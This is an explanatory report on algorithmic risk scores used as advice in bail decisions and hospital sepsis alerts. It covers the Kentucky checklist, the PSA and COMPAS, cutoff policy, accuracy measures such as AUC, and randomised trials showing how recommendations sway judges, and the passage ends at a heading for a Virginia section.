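# Algorithmic risk scores as advice to judges and doctors, and when the advice becomes the decision

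## What is a risk score, and how does it reach a judge or a doctor?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a specified outcome is, based on recorded facts about a person. Criminal courts in the United States use these scores mostly just after an arrest, when a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. They also use them at sentencing and parole. Pretrial scores estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, which researchers together call pretrial misconduct. Hospitals use risk scores to identify patients who may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), may need intensive care, or may die. Software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or suggestions about a particular patient is called clinical decision support.

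Risk scores predate the current interest in AI. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). A survey cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that by 2020 every US state used an algorithm somewhere in its criminal justice system. In both courts and hospitals, the score is formally advice, and a person makes the decision. How much discretion that person has depends partly on whether they receive a number, a label or a suggested action.

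### Kentucky's twelve questions

The tool that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013 is simple enough to score by hand. To build it, the state's pretrial agency used its own past cases to fit a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact is associated with an outcome. The result was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions, each worth a fixed number of points.

| Recorded fact | Points |
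|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or under a year in the area | 2 |
| Active warrant for failing to appear, or an earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
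| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A defendant with no verified address (2 points), no means of support (1), another case pending (7) and prior misdemeanours (2) would score 12, which is moderate. If the officer also recorded a history of drug abuse, the total would rise to 14, which is high. The pending case had the most weight. It alone made a defendant moderate risk, whereas a defendant without one needed at least 14 of the remaining 17 points to be rated high.

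Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer who had interviewed the defendant phoned the judge and described the person and the alleged incident. The officer could also report the risk category but not the points behind it, so a judge who heard "moderate" could not tell a 6 from a 13. The judge then decided in a few minutes. The category did not correspond to any particular probability of misconduct because, as Albright points out, the categories only rank people.

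### Two steps that the data cannot settle

Past cases can show that a pending charge is associated with later misconduct, and new cases can show that a score gives that charge the wrong weight, but neither can show where moderate risk ends and high risk begins. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending should count as high, and whether the cutoff should be lower for violent crime. They treat these as questions of values. A lower cutoff labels more people high-risk who would not have reoffended, and a higher one misses more people who will.

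A recommendation attaches a suggested action to a score or category, and choosing that action is a further policy decision. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature, facing a growing jail population, recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. About 90% of cases fell below the cutoff for recommended release, although judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, while the legislature's covered scores below 14. Legislators who wanted more money bail could have set the cutoff at 2 using the same predictions. Judges' decisions shifted after the law, although the calculation of risk had not changed.

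### The PSA and COMPAS

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, has the same structure. According to the Laura & John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), researchers searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for the best predictors of misconduct. Albright reports that the dataset used for the weights had 750,000 observations. The weights appear to come from a logistic regression (regression for yes-or-no outcomes), with the results rounded to whole numbers.

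The PSA uses nine factors: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge is pending, prior misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. It does not consider address, income or drug use, which all counted in Kentucky. Different subsets of the nine produce three results: a score from 1 to 6 for failing to appear, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag, present or absent, for a new violent arrest. In its *PSA Requirements* (2022), APPR, an organisation that supports courts using the tool, forbids merging the three into one score or calculating them by hand, and requires every report to list the person's results on all nine factors. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that each jurisdiction must write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions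 of release. Two counties can therefore attach different advice to identical scores.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the PSA reached the judge in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff looked up each defendant's record and gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. This judge had far more information than a Kentucky judge who was given one word over the phone.

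COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Equivant, is harder to describe because the company discloses little about it. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is much simpler, close to a weighted sum. COMPAS is also at the centre of the best-known dispute over racial bias in risk scores. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as higher risk far more often than white ones. The vendor replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at much the same rate. Imai and colleagues observe that most of the ensuing debate concerned the scores themselves and not what judges do with them.

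### A score on a hospital ward

In medicine, a score can be updated many times for the same patient. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results, medication and other entries in the record. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, builds the model into its record software. The company counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The median patient in that study at the University of Michigan received 93 predictions, whereas a defendant gets one assessment before a hearing.

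Most of these scores trigger no alert. When a score passes a cut-off that the health system has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment for sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two Houston emergency departments that used the model's first version. There, a pop-up appeared when a physician or nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached 6. Other hospitals show scores on a dashboard, list high-risk patients, link the alert to a ready-made set of orders or message a team. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that pop-ups were the most common form of alert.

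The cut-off is as much a policy choice here as in Kentucky. Wong and colleagues found that the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems. A patient with a score of 30 would have been well over that cut-off at Michigan and under it at Emory, in Georgia. The choice also depends on staffing. After researchers criticised the first version, Epic said that a low cut-off suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

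### How good are the predictions?

A score can produce a false positive, which is a warning about an outcome that does not happen, or a false negative, which is a missed case. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, does not distinguish between these errors and can be very misleading when the outcome is rare. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the newer sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of them with sepsis. With the cut-off at 25, the model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 87.6% of the other stays. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 87%. A program that never raised an alert would have been right 96.7% of the time but missed every sepsis case. The model's rates also imply roughly 650 true alerts and 3,800 false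 ones, or about six false alerts for every true one.

Because such figures change with the cut-off, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers all cut-offs. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A 2021 review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. Given one defendant who went on to misconduct and one who did not, these tools score the first higher about two times in three. A score is therefore informative, but a judge cannot know from it what a particular defendant will do.

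Hospital AUCs often look better than court AUCs. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside tests in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and found an AUC of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which warns of transfer to intensive care or death, and 0.65 for its first sepsis model. The second sepsis model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. However, the result depends heavily on how predictions are counted. Tuttle and colleagues got 0.86 when they took one peak score per hospital stay and 0.62 when they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences. Hospital and court AUCs are therefore a poor basis for ranking the tools against each other.

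Calibration is separate from ranking. When a well-calibrated tool gives a group of people a 10% risk, about 10% of them have the outcome. Few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration. Some scores are not meant to be probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, caution that a sepsis score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, though a hurried reader could easily assume it does.

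### What judges and doctors may weigh besides risk

Even with a perfect prediction, a judge would still have to decide the case. US bail law generally aims for the least restrictive terms that will secure the defendant's return to court and the public's safety. Some statutes, such as Iowa's, direct judges to consider flight and new crime along with other factors, while under New York's, as Imai and colleagues read it in 2020, only the risk of not appearing counted. The Dane County judge also had to consider the defendant's ties to the community. The judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes details from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family. At sentencing, judges also consider deterrence and retribution, neither of which is a prediction about the defendant.

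Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), a function of recorded facts X, and the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U is private information that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and it is the basis for arguing that a human should stay in charge. The argument for the algorithm is based on ε, the noise from cues such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, which sway judgment but reveal little about the outcome.

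Doctors have more discretion. A competent adult may refuse treatment whatever the score, and the doctor must weigh the benefit of acting early against the harm of unnecessary antibiotics or tests. At Stanford Hospital, when a patient's deterioration score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and physician to confer and work through a checklist. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, note that the alert required no particular clinical action and that the hospital excluded patients receiving only comfort care. A high risk of dying was no reason to escalate those patients' treatment.

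### From no advice to a binding rule

Albright arranges the possible roles of an algorithm along a spectrum of four settings.

| Setting | What the decision-maker receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | The case alone | A bail hearing without a risk score |
| Prediction only | A score or category | Kentucky before June 2011 |
| Prediction plus recommendation | A score or category and a suggested action | Kentucky after June 2011; the PSA with its matrix |
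| Binding rule | Nothing left to decide | A hypothetical law requiring release below 14 points |

Hospital alerts span the middle of the table. A score on a dashboard is only a prediction. Stanford's alert recommended a conversation, and a sepsis alert with a set of orders attached comes close to recommending treatment.

An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, such as when a judge detains someone recommended for release or releases someone recommended for detention. By this definition, a judge who receives only a prediction has nothing to override. Neither did a Kentucky judge facing a high-risk defendant, because the state made no recommendation in those cases. When the state did recommend release, the judge could easily override it by giving the officer on the phone a reason as brief as "flight risk".

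The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, as when a doctor orders antibiotics because of a false alarm. It can also lead them to miss what the system did not flag. In the Boston-area data, a cut-off of 25 would have given no prior warning in 38% of sepsis cases, and a nurse who assumed that patients without an alert were safe would have been wrong in all of those cases.

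## Why can a recommendation sway a decision more than the prediction behind it?

Kentucky judges who already knew a defendant was rated "moderate" risk learned nothing more about that risk from the advice to release the defendant without money bail, but the advice still changed what they did.

Advice can change a decision in three ways. It can inform, as when a doctor who thought sepsis unlikely sees a high score, raises the estimate and orders a blood test. It can shift blame, making it safer for the decision-maker to follow the advice or more dangerous to depart from it, even though the estimate of risk hasn't changed. And it can save effort, because a person who has been given an answer may stop looking for one and never examine the private information that justified having a human decide. Only the first of these depends on the prediction being any good. A doctor who follows wrong advice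 in an experiment could be doing so for any of these reasons, so counting how often people comply does not show why they do.

### Mistakes that show and mistakes that stay hidden

Judges can be blamed only for mistakes that others can see, and in bail decisions only mistaken releases are visible. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a robbery, there is a victim, a police report and a release order with the judge's name on it. If she jails a defendant who would have come to every hearing and stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out, because he never had the chance to do so. Courts therefore observe pretrial misconduct only among the people whom judges released, a gap in the data that researchers call the selective labels problem. McKay points to the same asymmetry in lending, where a bank sees which loans go bad but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.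 This asymmetry gives decision-makers a reason to be harsher than the risks warrant.

Albright builds a model of bail on this asymmetry, in which judges risk only their reputations. If a defendant posts money bail and then offends, the judge's reputation doesn't suffer, because the strict choice looks right in hindsight. This is a severe simplification, because judges presumably also care whether they jail people needlessly, but some evidence suggests that visible failures matter to them. Albright cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of scrutiny would explain that, but so would a shocking case making every defendant look more dangerous for a while.

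Doctors face a similar problem. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, contrast a missed diagnosis with an unnecessary test. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis may sue for malpractice, and the doctor must then show that the care was in line with accepted practice, which is harder after departing from an algorithm's advice. An unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. The parallel with bail is only partial, because a negative test result shows that the patient did not have the disease, while detaining a defendant doesn't show what the defendant would have done if released. Treatment is closer to detention, because when a patient receives antibiotics and recovers, the doctor often cannot know whether the patient needed them. McLaughlin and Spiess use the medical case to motivate a theory and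 did not measure how doctors behave.

### How the line moves when the risk does not

Suppose a judge rates the harm of detaining a defendant as 2 and the harm of misconduct after release as 10. Releasing someone with a 15% risk has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is less than 2, so she releases. At 30% the expected harm is 3, so she detains. The two choices are equally bad at a risk of 2/10, so her threshold is 20%.

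Now the legislature recommends release for this group. If a released defendant offends, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice, so the harm to her falls from 10 to 8. Her threshold for detention rises from 2/10, or 20%, to 2/8, or 25%. She now releases a defendant with a 23% risk, whom she would have detained before, although no estimate of risk has changed. The number of decisions that change depends on how many defendants fall between the two thresholds.

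Some defendants can pay money bail and avoid detention, so in Albright's version of the calculation the judge compares the cost of misconduct, multiplied by its probability, with the cost of detention, multiplied by the probability that money bail leads to detention. If half the defendants cannot pay, the expected cost of demanding money is 1, and the judge demands it when the risk exceeds 10% without the recommendation or 12.5% with it. The recommendation raises the threshold by the same proportion as before.

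A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect. If releasing someone against advice raised the cost of misconduct from 10 to 12, the threshold for detention would fall from 20% to about 17%. Albright gives anecdotes of both effects. During New York City's attempts at bail reform, some judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after his office had sought low bail for a man who went on to kill, and critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist told a reporter how hard it would be to let someone go after an algorithm had rated that person high-risk. These stories show that people talk about algorithmic advice as protecting decision-makers or exposing them to blame, but not how many decisions it changes.

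### The Kentucky experiment

The 2011 law makes it possible to test whether recommendations sway judges through information or through blame. If recommendations matter only because they convey predictions, the law should have had no effect, since it did not change the predictions. If they reduce the blame a judge faces for a lenient mistake, release without money bail should have risen for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the recommendation, and stayed the same for high-risk defendants, who did not.

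Albright analysed about 131,000 initial bail decisions from the period when Kentucky used its twelve-question checklist. Besides changing bail, the law, House Bill 463, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That would have changed the mix of people coming before judges, so Albright dropped the offences this rule covered.

The first design, differences-in-differences, compares the change in release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 to 16 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50% over the earlier 31%. Controlling for charge, judge, county, race and gender made little difference to the result. The method assumes that the two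 rates would have moved in parallel without the law. They did in the available months, but there were fewer than three because the state had revised its scoring in March.

The recommendation increased the rate of release without money bail at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants who scored 0, the rate rose 14.8 percentage points from 60%. For those who scored 13, near the top of the moderate range, it rose 10.1 points from 18%, an increase of more than half.

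The second design, differences-in-discontinuities, compares defendants on either side of the cutoff between 13 and 14 points. Their predicted risk is nearly the same, but after June 2011 only those below the cutoff came with a recommendation. The rate of release without money bail was then 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation does not account for the whole gap, because two other things also change at the cutoff. The judge hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate for defendants who scored 14.

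### Correcting for judges who had ignored the scores

The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which had been optional on the phone calls. Some judges may therefore have been hearing a prediction for the first time, and part of the effect could have come from that information rather than from the recommendation. Court records do not show what the officer and the judge discussed, so Albright had to infer how often they had used the category before the law.

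Crossing the lower cutoff, between 5 and 6 points, changes the label from low to moderate but leaves the recommendation the same. The change in label made a difference of 9.9 points after the law, when every judge was supposed to hear the label, and 7.9 points before it. If judges who heard the label reacted to it the same way in both periods, they must have used it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of the earlier cases.

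At the upper cutoff, the remaining 20% of cases could therefore inflate the estimate by a fifth of the effect that the label "high" has on judges. Albright sets an upper limit on that effect. Before the law, the whole gap was 6.5 points and the label was in use 80% of the time, so the label's full effect cannot exceed 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points. Subtracting this from the estimate of 6.2 leaves 4.6, so the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

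This range understates the uncertainty because it accounts for doubt about the label but not for sampling error. The estimates from before the law are noisy, and the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant. The calculation also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cutoffs, and that judges who had been ignoring the labels would respond to them like judges who had been using them.

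Albright's other, simpler check uses defendants charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors (no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases). They made up 7% of the data. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that such a person is low-risk, so making the label compulsory should have given judges almost no new information. Before the law, judges still denied about a third of these defendants release without money bail. After it, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

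| Defendants | Comparison rate of release without money bail | Increase in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk, uncorrected | 31% | 15–16 | About 50% |
| Near the 13/14 cutoff, uncorrected | 16% | 6.2 | About 40% |
| Near the 13/14 cutoff, corrected | 16% | 4.6–6.2 | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour charge, no risk factors | 66% | About 15 | About 22% |

The 50% and the 30–40% describe different people, so the 30–40% is not a corrected version of the 50%. Near the cutoff, the correction reduced the original estimate by at most a quarter. Albright could not calculate an equivalent correction for the whole low- and moderate-risk group, so 50% remains an upper limit on the recommendation's effect there.

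Two other studies that Albright discusses support the same conclusion. When US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their detention tool, releases fell by half, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined sentencing guidelines, an older form of advice computed from the facts of a case, which officials sometimes miscalculated. Judges gave longer sentences when an error had raised the recommendation and shorter ones when an error had lowered it. That result fits the effort explanation at least as well as the blame explanation, since a judge who had redone the calculation would have caught the mistake.

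### Whether the change lasted

The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first study of the 2011 law, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She used more than a million Kentucky criminal cases to measure the effect of the law as a whole, without separating the recommendation from the newly compulsory scores. She found a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in the number of people released from jail. Both can be true because a defendant who can pay is released with or without money bail, and when someone in Kentucky has not paid within 24 hours, a pretrial officer alerts the court so the judge can reconsider.

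Failures to appear and pretrial crime also rose. In principle, better predictions should let a court release more people without more misconduct, by choosing different people to release. One would expect these increases if judges had mainly raised the level of risk they would accept, as in the arithmetic above.

The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that gain had gone by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the outlet. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group, described judges as routinely overriding the tool. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers Kentucky and Virginia, also reports that many judges ignore the recommendations.

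Albright's data end in June 2013, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Albright measures a strong early response, and the other study follows its decay. That decay is hard to interpret because the advice also changed. Kentucky replaced its twelve-question checklist with the PSA in July 2013, and Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that later laws gave judges more leeway to disregard recommendations. Some of the reversal may have been a response to these weaker rules.

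Criminal Legal News also describes a 2019 study in which judges were more likely to ignore a release recommendation for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white ones. According to the magazine, judges treated "moderate" as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. If that is right, the same recommendation did not protect judges from blame equally in every case, or judges did not think it did.

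### Advice as a reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess model the influence of advice more generally. A designer chooses when an algorithm recommends the safe action (detain, or order the test) and when it recommends the risky one (release, or skip the test). The human then decides, using the recommendation and private information. Designer and human want to avoid the same two errors, which in the judge's case are needless detention and misconduct after release. If the first error carries a loss of A and the second a loss of B, a judge without advice should detain when the risk exceeds A/(A + B), or about 17% when A is 2 and B is 10. The earlier example gave 20% because it counted a loss for every detention, whereas this model counts one only when the defendant would have behaved if released.

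A recommendation can become a reference point, so that an error made while departing from it is worse for the decision-maker than the same error made while following it. McLaughlin and Spiess give two possible reasons. The first is institutional, since people who ignore advice and turn out to be wrong can face audits and backlash. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A judge who compares each outcome with what the recommended action would have produced experiences an error made against advice as a loss.

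If such losses count double, a recommendation to release raises the line to 2A/(2A + B), about 29%, and a recommendation to detain lowers it to A/(A + 2B), about 9%. The judge would then follow either recommendation for a defendant with a 20% risk. This shift is separate from the effect of anything the judge learns from the advice.

As a result, private information gets lost. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a judge and an algorithm that each have one clue, a random number between 0 and 1, about a defendant who will offend if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge working alone should detain when her number is above 0.5, and she will be wrong 25% of the time. Suppose the algorithm then recommends detention whenever its own number is above 0.5. A judge who uses this advice well detains above 0.25 when it is to detain and above 0.75 when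 it is to release, which halves her error rate to 12.5%. A judge who is too afraid ever to depart from the advice is still wrong 25% of the time, because she no longer uses her own clue. If her clue were the better one, she would do worse with the recommendation than without it.

The best advice can therefore differ from the action the algorithm would take if it were in charge. McLaughlin and Spiess show that, under certain conditions, the designer should recommend detention less often if people are afraid to override that recommendation. The designer can also let the algorithm return "don't know", or withhold the score in borderline cases. Withholding a score can help when a judge is afraid to depart from advice, because she then has to rely on what she knows about the case. It could only do harm if she had no such fear.

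A recommendation's extra influence on decisions is not always a defect. In the model's starting case, the human and the designer agree on how bad each error is. When they disagree, the extra influence can bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. For instance, the recommendation worked from the Kentucky legislature's point of view, at least for a time.

This model fits the Kentucky results awkwardly. In the model, a recommendation to release works by increasing the penalty for detaining someone who would have behaved. But as McLaughlin and Spiess note, nobody can see that error, so outside scrutiny should add little to the penalty. Their institutional account therefore implies that advice to detain should be powerful and advice to release rather weak, yet Kentucky's advice to release had a large effect. Albright's explanation avoids this difficulty because the recommendation reduces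 the penalty for a visible error made while following it. Loss aversion could also explain the result, since it acts on the judge's own sense of having erred, whether or not anyone else sees the error.

### What would count against the blame explanation

Albright's evidence is strong against the idea that recommendations only inform judges about risk, but much weaker as evidence for blame in particular, because several other explanations also predict more release without money bail. Judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because they disliked having to give a reason for an override, even one as short as two words. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed penalty of this kind, which applies to any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong, and find that it shifts the decision threshold in much the same way. Albright's own wording has varied.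 The April 2025 paper refers to reduced liability, another version of the abstract to "reputational cover", and a third only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions". The data support the last and broadest of these descriptions.

Saved effort explains the obviously low-risk cases less well. Those calls were short and there was little to look into, so a recommendation could not have saved the judge much work, yet release without money bail rose by about as many percentage points as in other cases. A habit of accepting the default, whatever it is, could still explain the rise.

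A direct test would vary who can see the advice. A recommendation that only the judge sees cannot protect her from blame, because no critic would know that she had followed it. If private advice moved decisions as much as public advice, avoiding blame could not be the main reason for the effect. If it is the main reason, the effect should also be larger for judges who face an election soon than for those about to retire, and larger where a mistake could lead to a violent crime than where it would probably lead to a missed hearing. Equal effects across those groups would count against this explanation. If researchers asked judges to estimate risk before and after the recommendation, a change in their estimates would also count against it, because the recommendation might then be swaying decisions by giving judges information about risk.

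The fading of the effect is some evidence against the simplest version of the blame explanation. If a recommendation shields judges from some of the blame, it should keep doing so for as long as it stands. To defend the explanation, one would have to show that this protection had weakened, for example because voters and newspapers kept blaming judges for releases that the state had recommended, or because later changes in the law made the advice easier to disown.

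## Do judges follow the scores they are given?

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed its judges the PSA in about half of bail cases. Imai and colleagues call this the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a working criminal court. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and prosecutors could not know which number would come next. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Researchers could therefore compare the judge's decision with the PSA's recommendation even when the judge had not seen it.

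The judge could require cash bail or order a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a signed promise to return to court. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
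|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Signature bonds in all cases | 75% | 74% |

When the judge had not seen the PSA, the judge's decision still agreed with it in 70% of cases. Both the judge and the formula rely heavily on the defendant's criminal record, so their answers often match. Only the extra 5.6 percentage points in the second column measure the PSA's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it, but in these counts 70% is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen it.

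When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA was usually stricter. In cases decided without seeing the PSA, the judge gave a signature bond 195 times when the PSA recommended cash bail, and required cash bail 89 times when it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the PSA moved some decisions towards cash bail and about as many away from it, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. That is why Imai and colleagues, who looked at the average, had reported little effect on the judge's decisions.

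### Did the judge make fewer mistakes?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again, and the other is cash bail for someone who would have caused no trouble on a signature bond. Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment still lets researchers measure how much it differs between the two halves of the trial. Both halves should contain the same share of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond, so if the judge gives signature bonds to more of them in one half, needless cash bail must be lower in that half by the same amount.

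In the first data that Imai and colleagues published, 494 of 943 defendants (52.4%) received a signature bond and had no new arrest when judges were not shown the PSA. When judges were shown it, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%). Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 percentage points, although no one can tell which defendants benefited. Signature bonds followed by a new arrest fell from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%. Chance could easily produce both differences in groups of this size. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake using slightly updated data and a more refined method, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest.

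*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results. The PSA moved decisions modestly but significantly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The PSA made no significant difference to new arrests, which occurred in 28% of cases with it and 27% without it, or to missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

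Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of any effect on crime, but are certain of neither. The first is that the PSA may have been poor at sorting defendants by risk in Dane County, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. However, that comparison includes only defendants who left jail before their case ended. If the riskiest people with high scores stayed in jail, the high-scoring group would look safer than it was. The second explanation is that cash bail has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a judge who followed perfect predictions could have prevented little misconduct by changing the bail. The lack of any effect on crime is therefore poor evidence that judges ignored the scores.

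### What one county can show

The trial is strong evidence about how the court commissioners who decided bail in one courthouse (most of the papers call them judges) responded to the PSA. It is much weaker evidence about judges in general, because it included too few commissioners to show how widely people differ in their response to advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this problem by simulating judges with different biases deciding the Dane County cases, to see how the estimated effect of the PSA would change.

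The 5.6 points could also understate or overstate the PSA's influence on a judge. The same officials decided cases with and without the printout. If they learned from the PSA how much weight to give a pending charge, they may have applied that lesson to the cases without it, which would shrink the difference between the two groups. The figure could be too high because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the PSA when the judge did. A defence lawyer who saw a favourable recommendation could argue harder for release, and the trial cannot separate the effect of that argument from that of the judge reading the score.

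The published analyses of decisions mostly use each person's first case. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of the 4,445 people in a larger Dane County dataset had at least two cases. A judge may well treat a repeat defendant differently from a new one, so results from first cases may not hold for all defendants.

### Utah's stricter judges

A second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, lets us see what happens when judges are stricter than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. The judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing, and did not see the defendant or hear from any lawyer. They read the charges, a police officer's account of a paragraph or two, any criminal record they chose to look up and, in the cases randomly assigned to include it, the PSA score.

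The PSA recommended release without money bail for about two thirds of these defendants. Judges' decisions matched that recommendation about 20% of the time when they could not see it and about 28% of the time when they could. The figures imply that overall agreement, including cases where the PSA advised against release, rose from about 42% to 48%.

The increase of about six points is close to Dane County's, although the Utah judges started from much lower agreement and disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction. In each place, the advice that went against local habit had the larger effect. This was advice to set cash bail in Dane County and advice to release in Utah. Advice can change little when it matches what a judge already planned to do. Utah's judges may also look strict partly because their local policy for turning PSA scores into recommendations is lenient.

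The Utah results also cast doubt on the idea that judges override mainly because they have private information. The Utah judges had almost none beyond the officer's short account, yet they overrode more often than the Dane County judge, who had lawyers and a defendant in the room. Most of the Utah overrides probably reflected a different view of which charges or risks justify cash bail.

### Virginia's tick box

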